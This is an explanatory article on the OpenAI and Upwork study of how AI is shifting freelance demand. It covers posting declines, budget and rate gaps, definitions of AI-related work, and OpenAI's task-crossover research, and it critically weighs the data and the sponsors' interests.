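# The OpenAI and Upwork study of how AI is changing demand for freelance work

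## The study and the marketplace behind it

*Work at the Frontier: AI's effect on freelance work* is a study of how artificial intelligence is changing the work businesses give to freelancers. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published it on 10 November 2026 with Upwork, a large online marketplace where clients find and pay freelancers. The publication consists of a web summary, a short document of key takeaways and a full report.

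OpenAI and Upwork report that the mix of services clients want from freelancers is changing as AI spreads. They also report that requests for AI now appear in a wider range of work, that postings combine skills in new ways, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), an article from a small Indian business site, reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher on AI-related postings than on comparable ones, while posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher and hours on hourly contracts about 41% higher. These associations do not show that adding AI to a project makes a client pay more for it.

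The study's price and hours figures all come from one marketplace, Upwork. The company reports more than 18 million professionals in 130 categories of work, and more than $30 billion in total transactions since its founding (Upwork, 2026). Clients and freelancers completed somewhat more than a million projects there in 2023, according to *Uplook 2023*, the company's own review of that year (Gertenbach, 2023), so most of the 18 million probably win no work in a given year.

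### From posting to payment

Suppose a shop owner wants someone to turn her customer support transcripts into a weekly report on trends. She writes a posting with a title, description, timeline and budget, and says whether she wants one freelancer or an agency and whether the job is one-off or ongoing. She then chooses between two kinds of contract, as Upwork's *Post a job* explains. For an hourly contract she gives a range of rates, and for a fixed-price contract she gives a rough initial budget for the whole project. If she doesn't know what to enter, Upwork's drafting tool suggests a range from similar projects.

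Freelancers answer with proposals, and each can name a price. They spend Connects, Upwork's internal credits, to apply, and can spend more to move a proposal up the list. The shop owner can also search for freelancers and invite them to apply. She shortlists some applicants, declines others, and makes an offer with a rate, dates and, for a fixed-price job, milestones, which are stages with a payment for each. The contract begins when the freelancer accepts, which Upwork treats as binding. The shop owner is not committed to anything until then, so a count of postings includes work that no one ever did.

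On hourly contracts, which pay at least $3 an hour, Upwork logs the freelancer's time through its own app and bills the client weekly. On fixed-price contracts, which pay at least $5, the client deposits the money for a milestone in escrow, an account that holds it until the client approves the work. Upwork charges the freelancer a service fee of 0% to 15% on both types of contract, and sets the rate for each contract individually.

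### Budgets, rates, hours and earnings

This process produces four quantities that are easy to confuse but can differ widely: the posted budget, the agreed price, the freelancer's earnings, and his earnings per hour. Suppose the shop owner posts her job with a fixed budget of $1,000. A freelancer offers to do it for $800, she agrees, and Upwork takes a 10% fee, so he earns $720. That is $36 an hour if the work took 20 hours, or $18 if it took 40. Researchers can't tell which from the payment records alone, because fixed-price contracts are paid by milestone rather than by logged time.

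Suppose she posts the same job as hourly work at $30 to $50. The study uses the midpoint, $40, as the posted hourly rate, though she and the freelancer agree on $35. Over the first 90 days he logs 20 hours in Upwork's app, which are the recorded hours. She pays $700, and he keeps $630 after the same 10% fee.

The study reports posted budgets, posted rates and recorded hours. As Makhana Mornings rightly stressed, none of these figures is what freelancers earned. Multiplying the rates by the hours would not give earnings either, because the rates come from postings and the hours come from a different group of jobs, in which a client hired someone and the freelancer logged time.

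### Tasks, exposure, substitution and complementarity

Economists who study automation mostly begin with tasks, the separate activities that make up a job. A bookkeeper, for example, sorts transactions and advises a client on whether she can afford a second van, and software that does the first may be no use for the second. In *Work at the Frontier*, the July report that opened OpenAI's series of the same name, Chin and Richmond (2026) trace this approach to a 2003 paper on computers by Autor, Levy and Murnane. They also discuss a more recent objection from the economist Joshua Gans, that most studies of AI treat the list of tasks in each job as fixed when they ask which of them a machine can do. Firms can change the list by splitting a job into narrower roles or merging tasks into a broader one. Freelance postings are a good place to look for such changes because clients decide which tasks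 to group together each time they post a project.

AI exposure is the degree to which AI could do or speed up the tasks in a kind of work. For example, translating a product manual is highly exposed, while repairing the product is much less so. Exposure alone does not predict that anyone will lose work, a point also made in OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a framework covering 921 occupations. Customers may want to deal with a person, or an institution may need someone who is accountable for the result. Lower costs can also raise demand. A manufacturer that once paid for a manual in two languages may order it in ten, and need people to check all of them.

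AI substitutes for a skill when it lowers demand for people who have it, and complements a skill when it raises that demand. ChatGPT substitutes for a copywriter when a café owner uses it to write menu descriptions she used to pay the copywriter for. AI complements a developer's skills when a retailer lets it answer customer emails and needs to hire a developer, whom it had no reason to hire before, to connect the AI to its order database. Both effects can happen to one freelancer in the same month. A total count of postings shows only the net effect, which is one reason to look at kinds of work separately.

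### Why OpenAI looks at freelancing

OpenAI explained its reasons for the series in its July report, *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026). Workers try new combinations of tasks with AI before their employers rewrite job descriptions or invent new titles, so data on how people use AI may reveal changes before official labour statistics do. OpenAI wants this evidence to guide policy and practice. The freelance study follows two earlier reports. The July report covered people using AI for tasks that historically belonged to another occupation, and September's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) covered which of those tasks become a regular part of people's work.

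The July findings make freelancing a natural subject for this programme. In a sample of more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users of ChatGPT, Chin and Richmond classed 16.8% as concerning another occupation's tasks, a pattern OpenAI calls task crossover. The share rises to 43.5% when generic work such as writing emails is excluded. Their examples include a marketer who fixes a problem on a website without waiting for a developer. This saves a colleague some time if the firm has a developer on staff, but it may remove a job posting if the firm would otherwise have hired one through Upwork. Among typical users, crossover was somewhat more common in workspaces with two to five ChatGPT seats (18.9% of messages) than in those with more than 100 (16.3%), and small businesses are among the clients Upwork most wants.

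The messages don't show what happens next, though. The marketer may fix the website and never think of hiring anyone, or may get halfway and then post a job for someone to finish it. Chin and Richmond warn against treating their numbers as estimates of which occupations will gain or lose jobs. Unlike the messages, Upwork's records include a dated request for work, a price and, where the client hired by the hour, a log of time. They also change quickly because every new project needs a new description, while a salaried employee's job description can go unchanged for years. Whether freelancing predicts what will happen to employment is a separate question.

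### What each company stands to gain

OpenAI sells AI and Upwork sells access to freelancers, so the two appear to compete. When a business replaces a freelancer with a chatbot, Upwork loses a fee and OpenAI may gain a customer. There is some evidence of this competition in firms' spending. Ryan Stevens of Ramp, which makes expense-management software, tracked spending by thousands of firms, and beSpacific's *Payrolls to Prompts* summarises his results. The share of spending that went to online labour marketplaces such as Upwork fell from 0.66% in the last quarter of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to providers of AI models rose from zero to 2.85%. AI may not account for the whole fall, because the period begins about a year before ChatGPT came out.

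OpenAI and Upwork have been partners since 2023, when they set up a programme called OpenAI Experts on Upwork. According to Gertenbach, it connects OpenAI's customers with freelancers who know AI and machine learning. Upwork also built an assistant for freelancers, Upwork Chat Pro, on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. In December 2025 the companies announced AI training and certification for freelancers on the marketplace, according to The AI Economy's *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* (2026).

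The closest tie between the two companies is an app that Upwork launched inside ChatGPT on 9 April 2026. At first, clients could use it to find freelancers and draft a job posting, but had to move to Upwork to continue. They can now also publish the posting and review proposals in ChatGPT, though Upwork's instructions say they must still send the offer and pay on its own site. A business owner who finds ChatGPT's help inadequate can therefore start hiring a person in the same conversation. Upwork offers a similar connection to Claude, the assistant made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

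Both companies therefore benefit if people believe that AI creates work for skilled freelancers. That belief would counter the charge that OpenAI's products destroy jobs, and it would give clients and shareholders a reason to think Upwork has a future. These interests are a reason to examine the evidence for that claim closely.

Different definitions of AI-related work would pick out very different jobs, at very different prices. A broad rule might count any posting that mentions ChatGPT, including one that merely allows a copywriter to use it, while a narrow rule might count only requests to build something with AI. AI-drafted postings are a further complication. Upwork has offered a tool that drafts postings since 2023, and it could add a skill that the client would not have thought to ask for.

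Upwork's own publications show how much the measured pay gap depends on what is compared. Upwork (2026) reported in July 2026 that freelancers who do AI work on its marketplace earn 34% more per hour than those who do not use AI. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* put the premium at more than 40%. The joint study found a gap of 1.5% in posted rates. These figures can be consistent because the larger ones describe what freelancers earn, while the 1.5% describes what clients advertise within the same month and subcategory (Upwork's narrow label for a kind of work). If AI work is concentrated in fields that already pay well, such as software, the premium measured across the whole marketplace will include much of the higher pay those fields offer regardless of AI.

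The choice of outcome can affect the conclusion just as much. In that same July release, Upwork reported that new contracts for generative AI and creative production had grown by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract had fallen by 13%. A company could report the growth in contracts as a boom even if a freelancer had to find more clients to earn the same money. In its one-line description of the joint study, OpenAI mentions larger budgets and more hours but not hourly rates, where the difference was smallest.

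It is hard for readers to check the study against its underlying data, because Upwork holds the postings and contracts and OpenAI holds the ChatGPT messages. Two weeks before the study, OpenAI released data for outside researchers in *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), covering 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Researchers can use those data to examine how people use ChatGPT for work, but not to re-sort Upwork's postings under a different definition of AI-related. Outsiders have also studied the freelance market independently, as in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, and comparing the joint study with their results is a better test of it than inferring anything from who sponsored it.

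These ties don't show that any finding is wrong. Upwork would hold the most detailed records of its own marketplace whoever its partners were. To refute the study, a critic would need to find a fault in how the researchers labelled or compared the postings, or have better data that gave a different result. The 1.5% figure is also some evidence against the view that the researchers simply produced what their employers wanted, since Upwork had been advertising premiums more than twenty times as large.

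## Which kinds of freelance work are growing and shrinking

Before examining how demand has shifted, OpenAI and Upwork compare what people use ChatGPT for with what clients hire freelancers to do. The comparison matters because ChatGPT directly replaces freelance work only when people use it for tasks they would otherwise have paid someone to do.

For the October release of ChatGPT data, OpenAI's researchers sorted consumers' work-related messages into activities from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. In the first quarter of 2026, 21.6% of these messages in the US asked for help making decisions and solving problems, according to *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026). Thinking creatively came second, at 15.6%, and writing up or recording information third, at 11.8%. Requests for advice grew from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year.

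These shares cover only work use of ChatGPT. In a 2025 study of 1.5 million queries, more than 70% had nothing to do with work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. OpenAI's summary of that research, *How people are using ChatGPT*, describes help with decisions as a key source of the product's value.

Clients on Upwork tend to want something more definite, such as an edited video. Video editing was a listed skill on 81,292 of the 448,118 jobs posted between April and June 2026, or nearly one in five, according to *The Upwork market in Q2 2026* (Ovcharenko, 2026). Ovcharenko founded GigRadar, which sells freelance agencies software for finding and bidding on Upwork jobs. A manager who asks ChatGPT whether to drop a supplier would probably never have posted a job about it, so much of the use of ChatGPT at work probably takes no work from freelancers.

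Going much further than that is hard because messages and postings are different units. The shop owner who wants a weekly report on her customer support transcripts writes one posting if she hires a freelancer. If she uses ChatGPT, she may send forty messages, some about analysing data, others about wording or which complaints to deal with first. OpenAI's shares therefore measure how often people ask about an activity and not, as Rijo points out, how much work ChatGPT does.

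The data also have a large gap on programming, because OpenAI left out company accounts and Codex, its coding product, where programmers have probably gone. "Interacting with computers", the O*NET activity that covers programming and software work, fell from 11.7% to 6.7% of US work messages in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and from 12.7% to 8.4% of German ones. Given the gap, these figures are not good evidence that developers had less to fear from AI than a year earlier, even when set beside Upwork's software postings.

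### A larger share of fewer postings

When OpenAI and Upwork say demand is shifting, they mean that the mix of work is changing. The mix can change whether the market is growing, shrinking, or staying the same size.

Suppose clients on a small marketplace publish 1,000 postings one year, 200 of them for design, and 720 the next year, 180 of them for design. A chart of shares would show design growing from 20% of postings to 25%, even though designers have 20 fewer jobs to bid on.

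A category's new share of postings equals its old share multiplied by its own growth factor and divided by the market's. In GigRadar's figures for spring 2026, postings that asked for an expert made up 26.7% of the market in the first quarter. Their number fell by 19.1% in the second quarter, while all postings fell by 14.2%, so their new share was 26.7% × 0.809 ÷ 0.858, or 25.2%. Entry-level postings fell by only 10.9%, so their share rose even though beginners had about a tenth fewer jobs to apply for.

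Computer work's share of US work messages on ChatGPT fell from 11.7% to 6.7% over the year. If the total number of US work messages grew by more than about 75%, people still sent more messages about computer work than before.

### Postings are down in almost every category

Vollna, another company that sells tools to freelancers, counted more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of the 12 main categories. Writing fell by 32%, IT and networking by 27%, and translation by 20%, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Translation fell least of the three, which is a little surprising because it is the textbook example of work that AI can do. Translators may have already lost much of their work before 2025.

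Ovcharenko found that the decline continued into 2026 and became steeper. GigRadar, which collects Upwork's public postings and removes duplicates, counted about 613,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and 448,118 in the second quarter of 2026, a fall of 27% in nine months. Postings fell in all twelve categories in the latest quarter. Engineering and legal work fell only 3.8% each, while IT and networking fell 22.1%. Web, mobile and software development lost about 24,500 postings, a third of that quarter's total loss.

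Makhana Mornings noted that the joint study's price and hours data end in April 2026, before most of that quarter.

Vollna and GigRadar both stand to gain when freelancers are worried. GigRadar's report closes with the line "A smaller market punishes a bad lane faster" and an offer of a demonstration. This is a good reason to be wary of its advice on where to bid, but a weaker reason to doubt the fall, because two competing companies found it and Upwork's management has also described pressure on its client numbers. Ovcharenko also argued in March that the market was not shrinking, then withdrew the claim in July when the new counts contradicted it.

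Client spending has held up much better than job postings. Upwork's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $191.7 million, only 1.7% less than a year earlier, according to StockStory's *UPWK Q2 Deep Dive* (2026). Some of this gap must come from contracts that began in earlier quarters and from business with large companies that never appears in public listings. But a gap would also appear if many of the missing postings were for small jobs or would never have led to a hire.

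### Whether small jobs are disappearing fastest

In June 2025, Upwork presented data on AI replacing low-complexity, repetitive work while creating demand for AI-related jobs, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). Upwork described the substitution in its research as "real, but limited and transitional."

Upwork's executives sounded less relaxed in 2026. On the first-quarter earnings call, they acknowledged that AI was hurting client activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu. In the second quarter, they said the automation of less complex work and changes in Google Search were holding down the number of active clients. The company also cut its revenue forecast for the year from $775 million to $740 million, according to StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026).

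In its latest results, for the third quarter, Upwork (2026) reported that clients bought $914 million of services and that its own revenue was $186 million. Chief executive Hayden Brown described a "rotation toward higher-value, more complex work and larger clients".

Ovcharenko tested the claim about small contracts by comparing the first two quarters of 2026, and found nearly the reverse of what Upwork's account would predict. The claim is plausible, though, because someone who would have paid $60 for a poster can now try ChatGPT first and loses little if the result is bad.

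| Kind of posting | Change, first to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| All postings | −14.2% |
| Fixed price, under $100 | −12.2% |
| Fixed price, under $500 | −12.9% |
| Fixed price, over $5,000 | −18.8% |
| Hourly, $50 to $74 | −19.5% |
| Hourly, $75 and over | −16.5% |
| Entry level | −10.9% |
| Expert level | −19.1% |
| Needs a live person | −1.6% |
| Delivered as a digital file | −19.9% |

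Fixed-price jobs under $500 fell from 168,593 to 146,860. They made up about 32% of all postings in the first quarter and about 29% of the loss, so they declined proportionally slightly less than postings overall. The median budget in this group barely changed, going from $74.90 to $74.62. Ovcharenko concluded that AI is removing cheap jobs without lowering the pay for those that remain.

That is decent evidence that small postings were not disappearing faster than large ones in the spring of 2026. It is much weaker evidence against what Upwork's executives said.

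They were talking about contracts, while Ovcharenko counted postings. A six-hour job at $60 an hour is a $360 contract, but it sits in the $50 to $74 hourly-rate band, which fell the most. Some of the apparent loss of senior contracting may therefore be a loss of small contracts.

Small postings may also have become less likely to lead to a contract. The share of postings from clients with a verified payment method fell by 2.2 percentage points, to 78.4%. Clients replied to 5.2% of the proposals that GigRadar's customers sent for writing jobs, down from 9.4% a quarter earlier, although late replies will raise the newer figure somewhat.

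The timing is a problem too. Upwork's executives made the remark about small contracts when discussing the first quarter, which is Ovcharenko's starting point. If the most replaceable small jobs had already gone by then, the spring count would cover only the less replaceable ones.

Fiverr, a marketplace known for small fixed-price jobs, shows some sign of such a split. According to Huxiu, it had 21.9% fewer active buyers in the twelve months to the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while the number of clients who completed projects worth more than $1,000 grew by 13%.

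A job's price is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. A $5,000 website may be more exposed to AI than a $50 job that involves phoning twenty restaurants. Ovcharenko found far larger differences when he grouped postings by what the work physically requires than when he grouped them by budget. Postings for work that needs a live person hardly fell, while those for work delivered as a file fell by a fifth. Presentation design fell by 38.9%, infographics by 37.0%, and wireframes and mock-ups by 36.8%.

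This is the pattern one would expect if clients were making these things with AI, though firms can also easily postpone presentations and brand guidelines when money is short. Ovcharenko found the grouping by sorting skills by how much they had changed, then looking for what the skills that gained had in common. Such a grouping will always fit the quarter it came from, and it would be more convincing if it also predicted changes in the next quarter.

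### Entry-level postings

The two companies' counts conflict most on entry-level work. According to Huxiu, Vollna found that entry-level jobs fell from almost 15% of Upwork postings in 2024 to less than 9% in 2025. Since postings fell in nearly every category that year, the number of entry-level jobs must have dropped by around 40% or more.

By Vollna's count, it fell again in the first half of 2026, from 106,485 to 75,268. This was a 29.3% drop, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Huxiu does not specify whether the comparison is with the previous six months or the same months of 2025.

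Ovcharenko found that entry-level postings fell more slowly than expert ones and called this the opposite of the story in which AI wipes out junior work first. A single quarter cannot support that conclusion, because entry-level work had already lost two-fifths of its share the year before. The two counts would be consistent if most of the decline in entry-level work came in 2025 and early 2026, and expert work began falling faster in the spring. The companies may also have gathered or classified the postings differently, and one of the counts may be wrong.

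Few of the newer AI jobs are open to beginners. According to Vollna, only about 4% of IT and networking postings that involve AI are entry-level, and almost 47% are for experts. Huxiu describes a $1,000 automation job from September 2026 that required two years of experience with a single workflow tool and experience troubleshooting real systems.

### Other reasons clients might post less

None of these counts separates the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Economists have tried to isolate AI's effect by comparing kinds of work that are more and less exposed to it, before and after ChatGPT's release. The counts can still be used to check the most obvious alternative explanations.

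Seasonality is the easiest problem to deal with. Clients may well post more jobs in January than in June, which could distort Ovcharenko's comparison of budget bands because it covers only two quarters. But a seasonal dip should reverse within a year, and GigRadar has recorded four quarterly falls in a row. Vollna avoids the problem by comparing 2025 with 2024.

Fees are a heavier burden on small jobs. According to Ovcharenko, a web development proposal costs about $1.90 in Connects, but so few clients reply that a freelancer spends about $51 for each first reply. In engineering, where clients reply more often, the figure is about $18. If proposals for small jobs cost as much as others and get replies as rarely, each first reply costs roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the median small budget, before Upwork's service fee. Good freelancers might therefore ignore small jobs, and clients who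 receive poor proposals might stop posting them. But an unchanged fee cannot explain a sudden fall, and Ovcharenko lists no fee increase among Upwork's changes in the second quarter. Small jobs also held up better than large ones.

The Google Search explanation is weaker than it sounds, at least for the spring. If fewer people were finding Upwork through Google, postings from new clients should have fallen more than postings from returning clients. Instead, first-time clients' share of postings rose from 32.4% to 34.6%. Applied to GigRadar's totals, these shares imply that postings from first-time clients fell by about 8% and postings from returning clients by about 17%, so returning clients account for roughly four-fifths of the loss. Search could still have contributed with a delay, because people who didn't find Upwork in 2025 could not be returning clients in 2026.

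Posting counts may also miss some of the demand. Ovcharenko describes Upwork's ChatGPT app as a channel that bypasses the normal posting flow. If a client uses it to find one freelancer and hires that person directly, the job may never be posted publicly. The app seems unlikely to explain much of the decline, which began three quarters before the app existed, but it will make posting counts harder to interpret in future.

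The wider economy is the most serious alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in postings. In an Upwork survey in December 2025, fewer than one in three business leaders described economic conditions as favourable. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, postings from clients fell by 31.3% in France, 25.6% in the Netherlands and 18.1% in the UK. They fell by only 4.1% in India and rose by 6.3% in Pakistan. Ovcharenko thinks this points to tariffs, energy prices and interest rates, which hit a European firm harder than a start-up in Karachi.

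That reading is reasonable, but the geography fits an AI explanation about as well. Firms in rich countries pay more for labour, so they save more by replacing it, and they may also have adopted AI sooner. Ovcharenko uses the fall at Fiverr to rule out a cause specific to Upwork, but AI, a weak economy or a change in Google Search could each explain a decline at both marketplaces.

A weak economy alone less easily explains why some kinds of work fell much more than others. IT and networking fell 22.1%, while engineering fell 3.8%. AI probably explains part of that difference, but the counts cannot establish how much.

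### Where demand has grown

No category on Upwork grew in the second quarter of 2026, so the growth is in narrower kinds of work, and some of it has little to do with AI. Postings for videography, which is done in person, rose by 5.8% to 7,299, according to Ovcharenko. In December 2025, Upwork reported 23% more interest in freelancers with project management skills, which it linked to firms trying to operate more efficiently in an uncertain economy.

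The largest growth figures are for AI-related work. In its *In-Demand Skills 2026* report, Upwork reported that US clients' spending on AI-related skills grew 109% in a year. Spending on AI-related work across the whole marketplace rose more than 40% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu. Projects in which a client hires someone to repair or finish AI output grew 70% in a year, and in software development they reached 8.3 times their 2023 level.

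Growth rates like these can mislead in the same way as shares. Suppose AI-related work makes up 5 of every 100 postings and doubles to 10, while the other 95 fall by 15% to about 81. Total postings would fall by about 9%, and a freelancer who doesn't do AI-related work would see only the 15% fall.

Revenue from freelance work has not always grown as fast as the amount of work. Upwork's research found that the volume of professional services in which freelancers use AI grew by 72% in a year, while revenue from them grew by 22%. Revenue from the most basic AI tasks fell by 28%. Competition is one likely reason. On Freelancer, another marketplace, projects involving generative AI attracted 1.88 times as many bids as ordinary ones in 2025, according to Huxiu.

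Upwork presents Marcus Grimm, a marketing automation specialist with more than 20 years' experience, as a success story. He used AI to cut the time he spent on each client from ten hours a week to five, went from about four clients to eight, and charged some of the new ones 20% more. He still works about 40 hours a week, but he now does work that would previously have taken two people.

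## What AI-related postings ask freelancers to do

An AI project on Upwork might involve building a chatbot, making an advert with a video generator, or fixing an article that a chatbot wrote badly. In their joint study, OpenAI and Upwork found that requests for AI had spread to new fields, that clients were combining tasks differently, and that AI-related postings as a group had become more varied. It matters to freelancers whether clients now want different work or are describing the same work in newer words.

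### What makes a posting AI-related

An AI-related posting is one that the study labels as involving AI, and a job can involve AI in several ways.

Some clients want a freelancer to build an AI system. According to Upwork, "AI agent" and "AI developer" were two of the three most common AI searches on its platform in one month. The ranking covers only searches about AI, so it doesn't show how often clients look for AI developers compared with other freelancers. Upwork also counted about 80,000 freelancers with the skills to design, develop, deploy or train AI systems.

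Other clients want a freelancer to use AI as a tool, for example to generate backgrounds for product photos. This kind of work is hard to separate from other freelance work because many freelancers use AI even when the client doesn't ask. On Fiverr, 76% of freelancers already use AI tools, according to Huxiu. A freelancer may write an article the same way whether or not the client mentions ChatGPT.

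There are also clients who want someone to correct what an AI produced, and clients who mention AI only in passing.

A researcher could look for AI-related postings by searching the text for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT", by checking which skills the client selected, or by using a language model to classify the work the freelancer would have to do. The three methods give different results for some ordinary requests, as these invented examples show.

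| Request | Word search | Selected skills | Judgement of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a chatbot that can look up orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write 20 product descriptions, ChatGPT allowed | Yes | Probably not | Depends on whether permission counts |
| Rewrite our blog posts, which sound robotic | No | No | Only if the model guesses that AI wrote them |
| Design a logo for an AI start-up | Yes | No | No |
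| Write our company history, no AI please | Yes | No | No |

A word search would count the client who bans AI as asking for it. None of the methods would reliably identify the blog post job, even though it may exist only because of AI.

How researchers identify AI-related postings affects trends as well as totals. A word search will show AI spreading across fields as people get used to mentioning ChatGPT, even if clients are buying the same work as before. If researchers instead use the skills that clients select, the count will rise when a marketplace adds "AI video editing" to its menu, because some clients will choose it for jobs they would have listed under "video editing". Judging the task itself is less prone to both problems, but researchers then have to decide whether using AI must be necessary, expected or merely allowed for a posting to count.

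### Measuring a broader mix

AI-related postings can become more varied as a group without any single job becoming broader. Suppose clients publish 100 postings one year, all for chatbots, and 100 the next, half for chatbots and half for video adverts. Each one would still ask for only one kind of work. The claim that clients are combining tasks within a posting matters more to a freelancer deciding whether to learn a second trade.

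The simplest way to measure breadth is to count the subcategories that contain at least one AI-related posting. But this count rises with the number of AI-related postings, so a growing market would appear to be broadening even if nothing else changed. If postings arrive at random, a subcategory that averages one AI-related posting a month will have at least one in about 63% of months. Doubling the average to two raises that share to about 86%.

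Shares are better than counts for measuring how widely AI-related postings are spread across fields. One standard measure squares each field's share of the postings, adds the squares, and divides one by the total. If software has 70% of AI-related postings, data work 20% and design 10%, the result is about 1.9, meaning the postings are about as spread out as if they were divided equally between two fields. If the shares become 45% for software, 20% each for data work and design, and 15% for writing, the result is about 3.3. Doubling the number of postings in every field would not change the result.

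The number of postings that ask for two skills together should be compared with the number expected by chance. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 postings ask for copywriting and 500 ask for workflow automation, which means connecting programs so that they pass work to each other. If clients picked skills independently, about 50 postings would ask for both. If 150 do, the pair is three times as common as expected by chance. A researcher could track that ratio from year to year.

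Counting new pairs of skills without comparing them with chance would be misleading. A posting that lists five skills contains 10 pairs, while one that lists eight contains 28, so if clients started writing longer lists, some pairs would appear for the first time for that reason alone. The comparison corrects for part of this, because longer lists also make each skill more common, which raises the number of pairs expected by chance.

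### One brief, task by task

The shop owner who wants a weekly report on her customer support transcripts is asking for several kinds of work in one posting. The freelancer first prepares the data by exporting the transcripts and removing customers' names and addresses. He then writes instructions for a language model to sort the complaints by type, the only step that requires AI. He checks a few hundred results by hand, and has to know enough about the shop to tell a late delivery from a lost one. After that he charts the trends, writes a page on what the shop should fix, and leaves a guide so that the staff can run the system without him.

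The client would probably never have ordered this report without a language model, because paying someone to read thousands of transcripts would cost more than the answer is worth. Without the AI step, the other tasks in her posting would have little purpose. The job is therefore a genuinely new combination of tasks, and AI complements the skills of the freelancer who does it.

Many long briefs ask for less novel work. Makhana Mornings describes an AI software project that requires a prototype, a connection to the client's existing system, testing and documentation. It sensibly advises freelancers to treat these as separate obligations when they quote a price, but developers were doing all four before ChatGPT existed. Similarly, a café owner who asks for a menu redesign "using the latest AI tools" would need the same designer if she left out that phrase.

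### What ChatGPT users do outside their own occupation

OpenAI's July research on task crossover gives some reason to expect broader jobs. Of more than 800,000 work messages from users in eight occupation groups, such as marketing, finance and engineering, 16.8% concerned another occupation's tasks.

A model classifies a message using up to nine earlier messages from the conversation as context. It first matches the message to a broad work activity in O*NET, then to a more detailed activity, such as "create marketing materials", within that broad activity or one of the five most similar to it. OpenAI counts the detailed activity as part of the user's stated occupation if O*NET links the two directly, or if the activity's description scores at least 0.80 for similarity to an activity already included, where 1 is a perfect match.

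OpenAI sets aside generic messages before counting crossover. These involve activities that resemble the work of most of the occupation groups, such as scheduling and writing emails, and they made up 61.5% of the total. Another 21.8% of messages concerned the user's own occupation, and 16.8% were crossover. Crossover therefore accounts for 16.8 ÷ (16.8 + 21.8), or 43.5%, of the occupation-specific messages. The 43.5% figure is accurate, but it excludes most of what these people used ChatGPT for at work.

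Among occupation-specific messages, the share involving another occupation's tasks was 77% for customer experience workers, 75% for designers, 69% for human resources workers, 56% for legal workers and 53% for marketers. People in other jobs took up marketing and engineering tasks most, which on average made up 8.9% and 7.4% of their messages, respectively. Design tasks made up only 1.7%.

The design figure of 1.7% is surprising because Upwork postings for presentation design and infographics fell by more than a third in a single quarter. OpenAI's sorting of tasks may explain some of the difference. It treats developing promotional materials as marketing, and that category includes requests for flyers, presentations and graphics, although a shop owner hiring someone to make a flyer might well look for a designer. People outside design may therefore be using ChatGPT for more design work than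 the 1.7% suggests.

The same problem can also exaggerate crossover. OpenAI lists creating marketing materials among the tasks that recur across occupations, and found that the task's share was highest among designers. But freelance designers made brochures long before they had AI. O*NET describes how the economy has historically divided work, and small firms may never have divided it that way.

OpenAI's researchers caution that they cannot tell whether AI is creating new cross-occupation work or helping people with responsibilities they already had, according to Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026). This seriously limits the use of the 43.5% figure as evidence of change. There is no equivalent figure for 2021, when a marketer who now uses AI to fix her firm's website may already have been fixing it with the help of a search engine.

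The messages also don't show whether anyone used the answers or whether a specialist checked them. In addition, the occupations come from people's ChatGPT Business accounts, while the messages come from their individual accounts. A lawyer who uses a company account for contracts and her own for everything else would appear to do less legal work than she does. Other people may divide their use the opposite way.

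### Which new tasks become habits

A task that someone tries once may have little effect on whom a business hires, so OpenAI's follow-up in September looked at which crossover tasks people came back to. The researchers analysed more than 1.5 million work-related messages that US users sent between April and July 2026, according to *OpenAI最新研究* (2026) by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

Prompts about another occupation's tasks were on average 20 characters shorter than prompts about the user's own. They included examples and background more often, and were slightly more likely to ask the model to check something. The researchers call this borrowing expertise, because the users seemed to want the problem solved more than they wanted to learn to solve it themselves.

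OpenAI also followed about 6,200 workers over the four months. Crossover tasks that they had tried before made up 13.1% of their AI work activity in April, 20.5% in May, 24.0% in June and 25.9% in July. The share nearly doubled, but some of the increase may come from how it was measured. If the researchers' record of each person begins in the spring, a task first tried in March or earlier looks new in April, and by July the record covers more months in which the person could have tried it. The slowing increase is consistent with this partial explanation.

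The comparison between workers avoids most of that problem. Someone who used AI for a particular crossover task in one month had a 23.6% chance of using it for that task again the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who had not. This may be habit, or the task may have already been a recurring part of the person's job.

The tasks differ greatly in how often people return to them.

| Crossover task | Chance of repeating it the month after first use |
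|---|---|
| Communicating with customers | 54.1% |
| Advertising or promotional copy | 44.2% |
| Making marketing materials | 37.3% |
| Explaining financial information to clients | 15.0% |
| Presenting business information | 14.9% |
| Legal research | 9.9% |

Cailian Press (财联社) attributes the gap to risk, since a bad marketing email does less harm than bad legal advice. That is plausible, but the tasks also come up at different rates. A small firm may answer customers every day and need legal research twice a year, so its monthly repeat rate for legal research would be low even if it used ChatGPT every time.

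Promotional copy and marketing materials are the most worrying entries for freelancers, because businesses need them regularly and often buy them from outside. A café owner who writes her own promotions every month probably no longer hires a copywriter. The evidence that these habits spread between colleagues was slight. Where someone in a workplace already used AI for a crossover task, 3.1% of the others took it up the next month, compared with 2.5% where no one did.

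OpenAI suggests that if these activities become regular responsibilities, jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same. In a 2020 study that OpenAI cited in July, Atalay, Phongthiengtham, Sotelo and Tannenbaum found that a substantial share of the long-run change in the tasks people do happened within existing job titles. Because jobs were already changing before ChatGPT, the broadening of a job is not by itself evidence that AI caused it.

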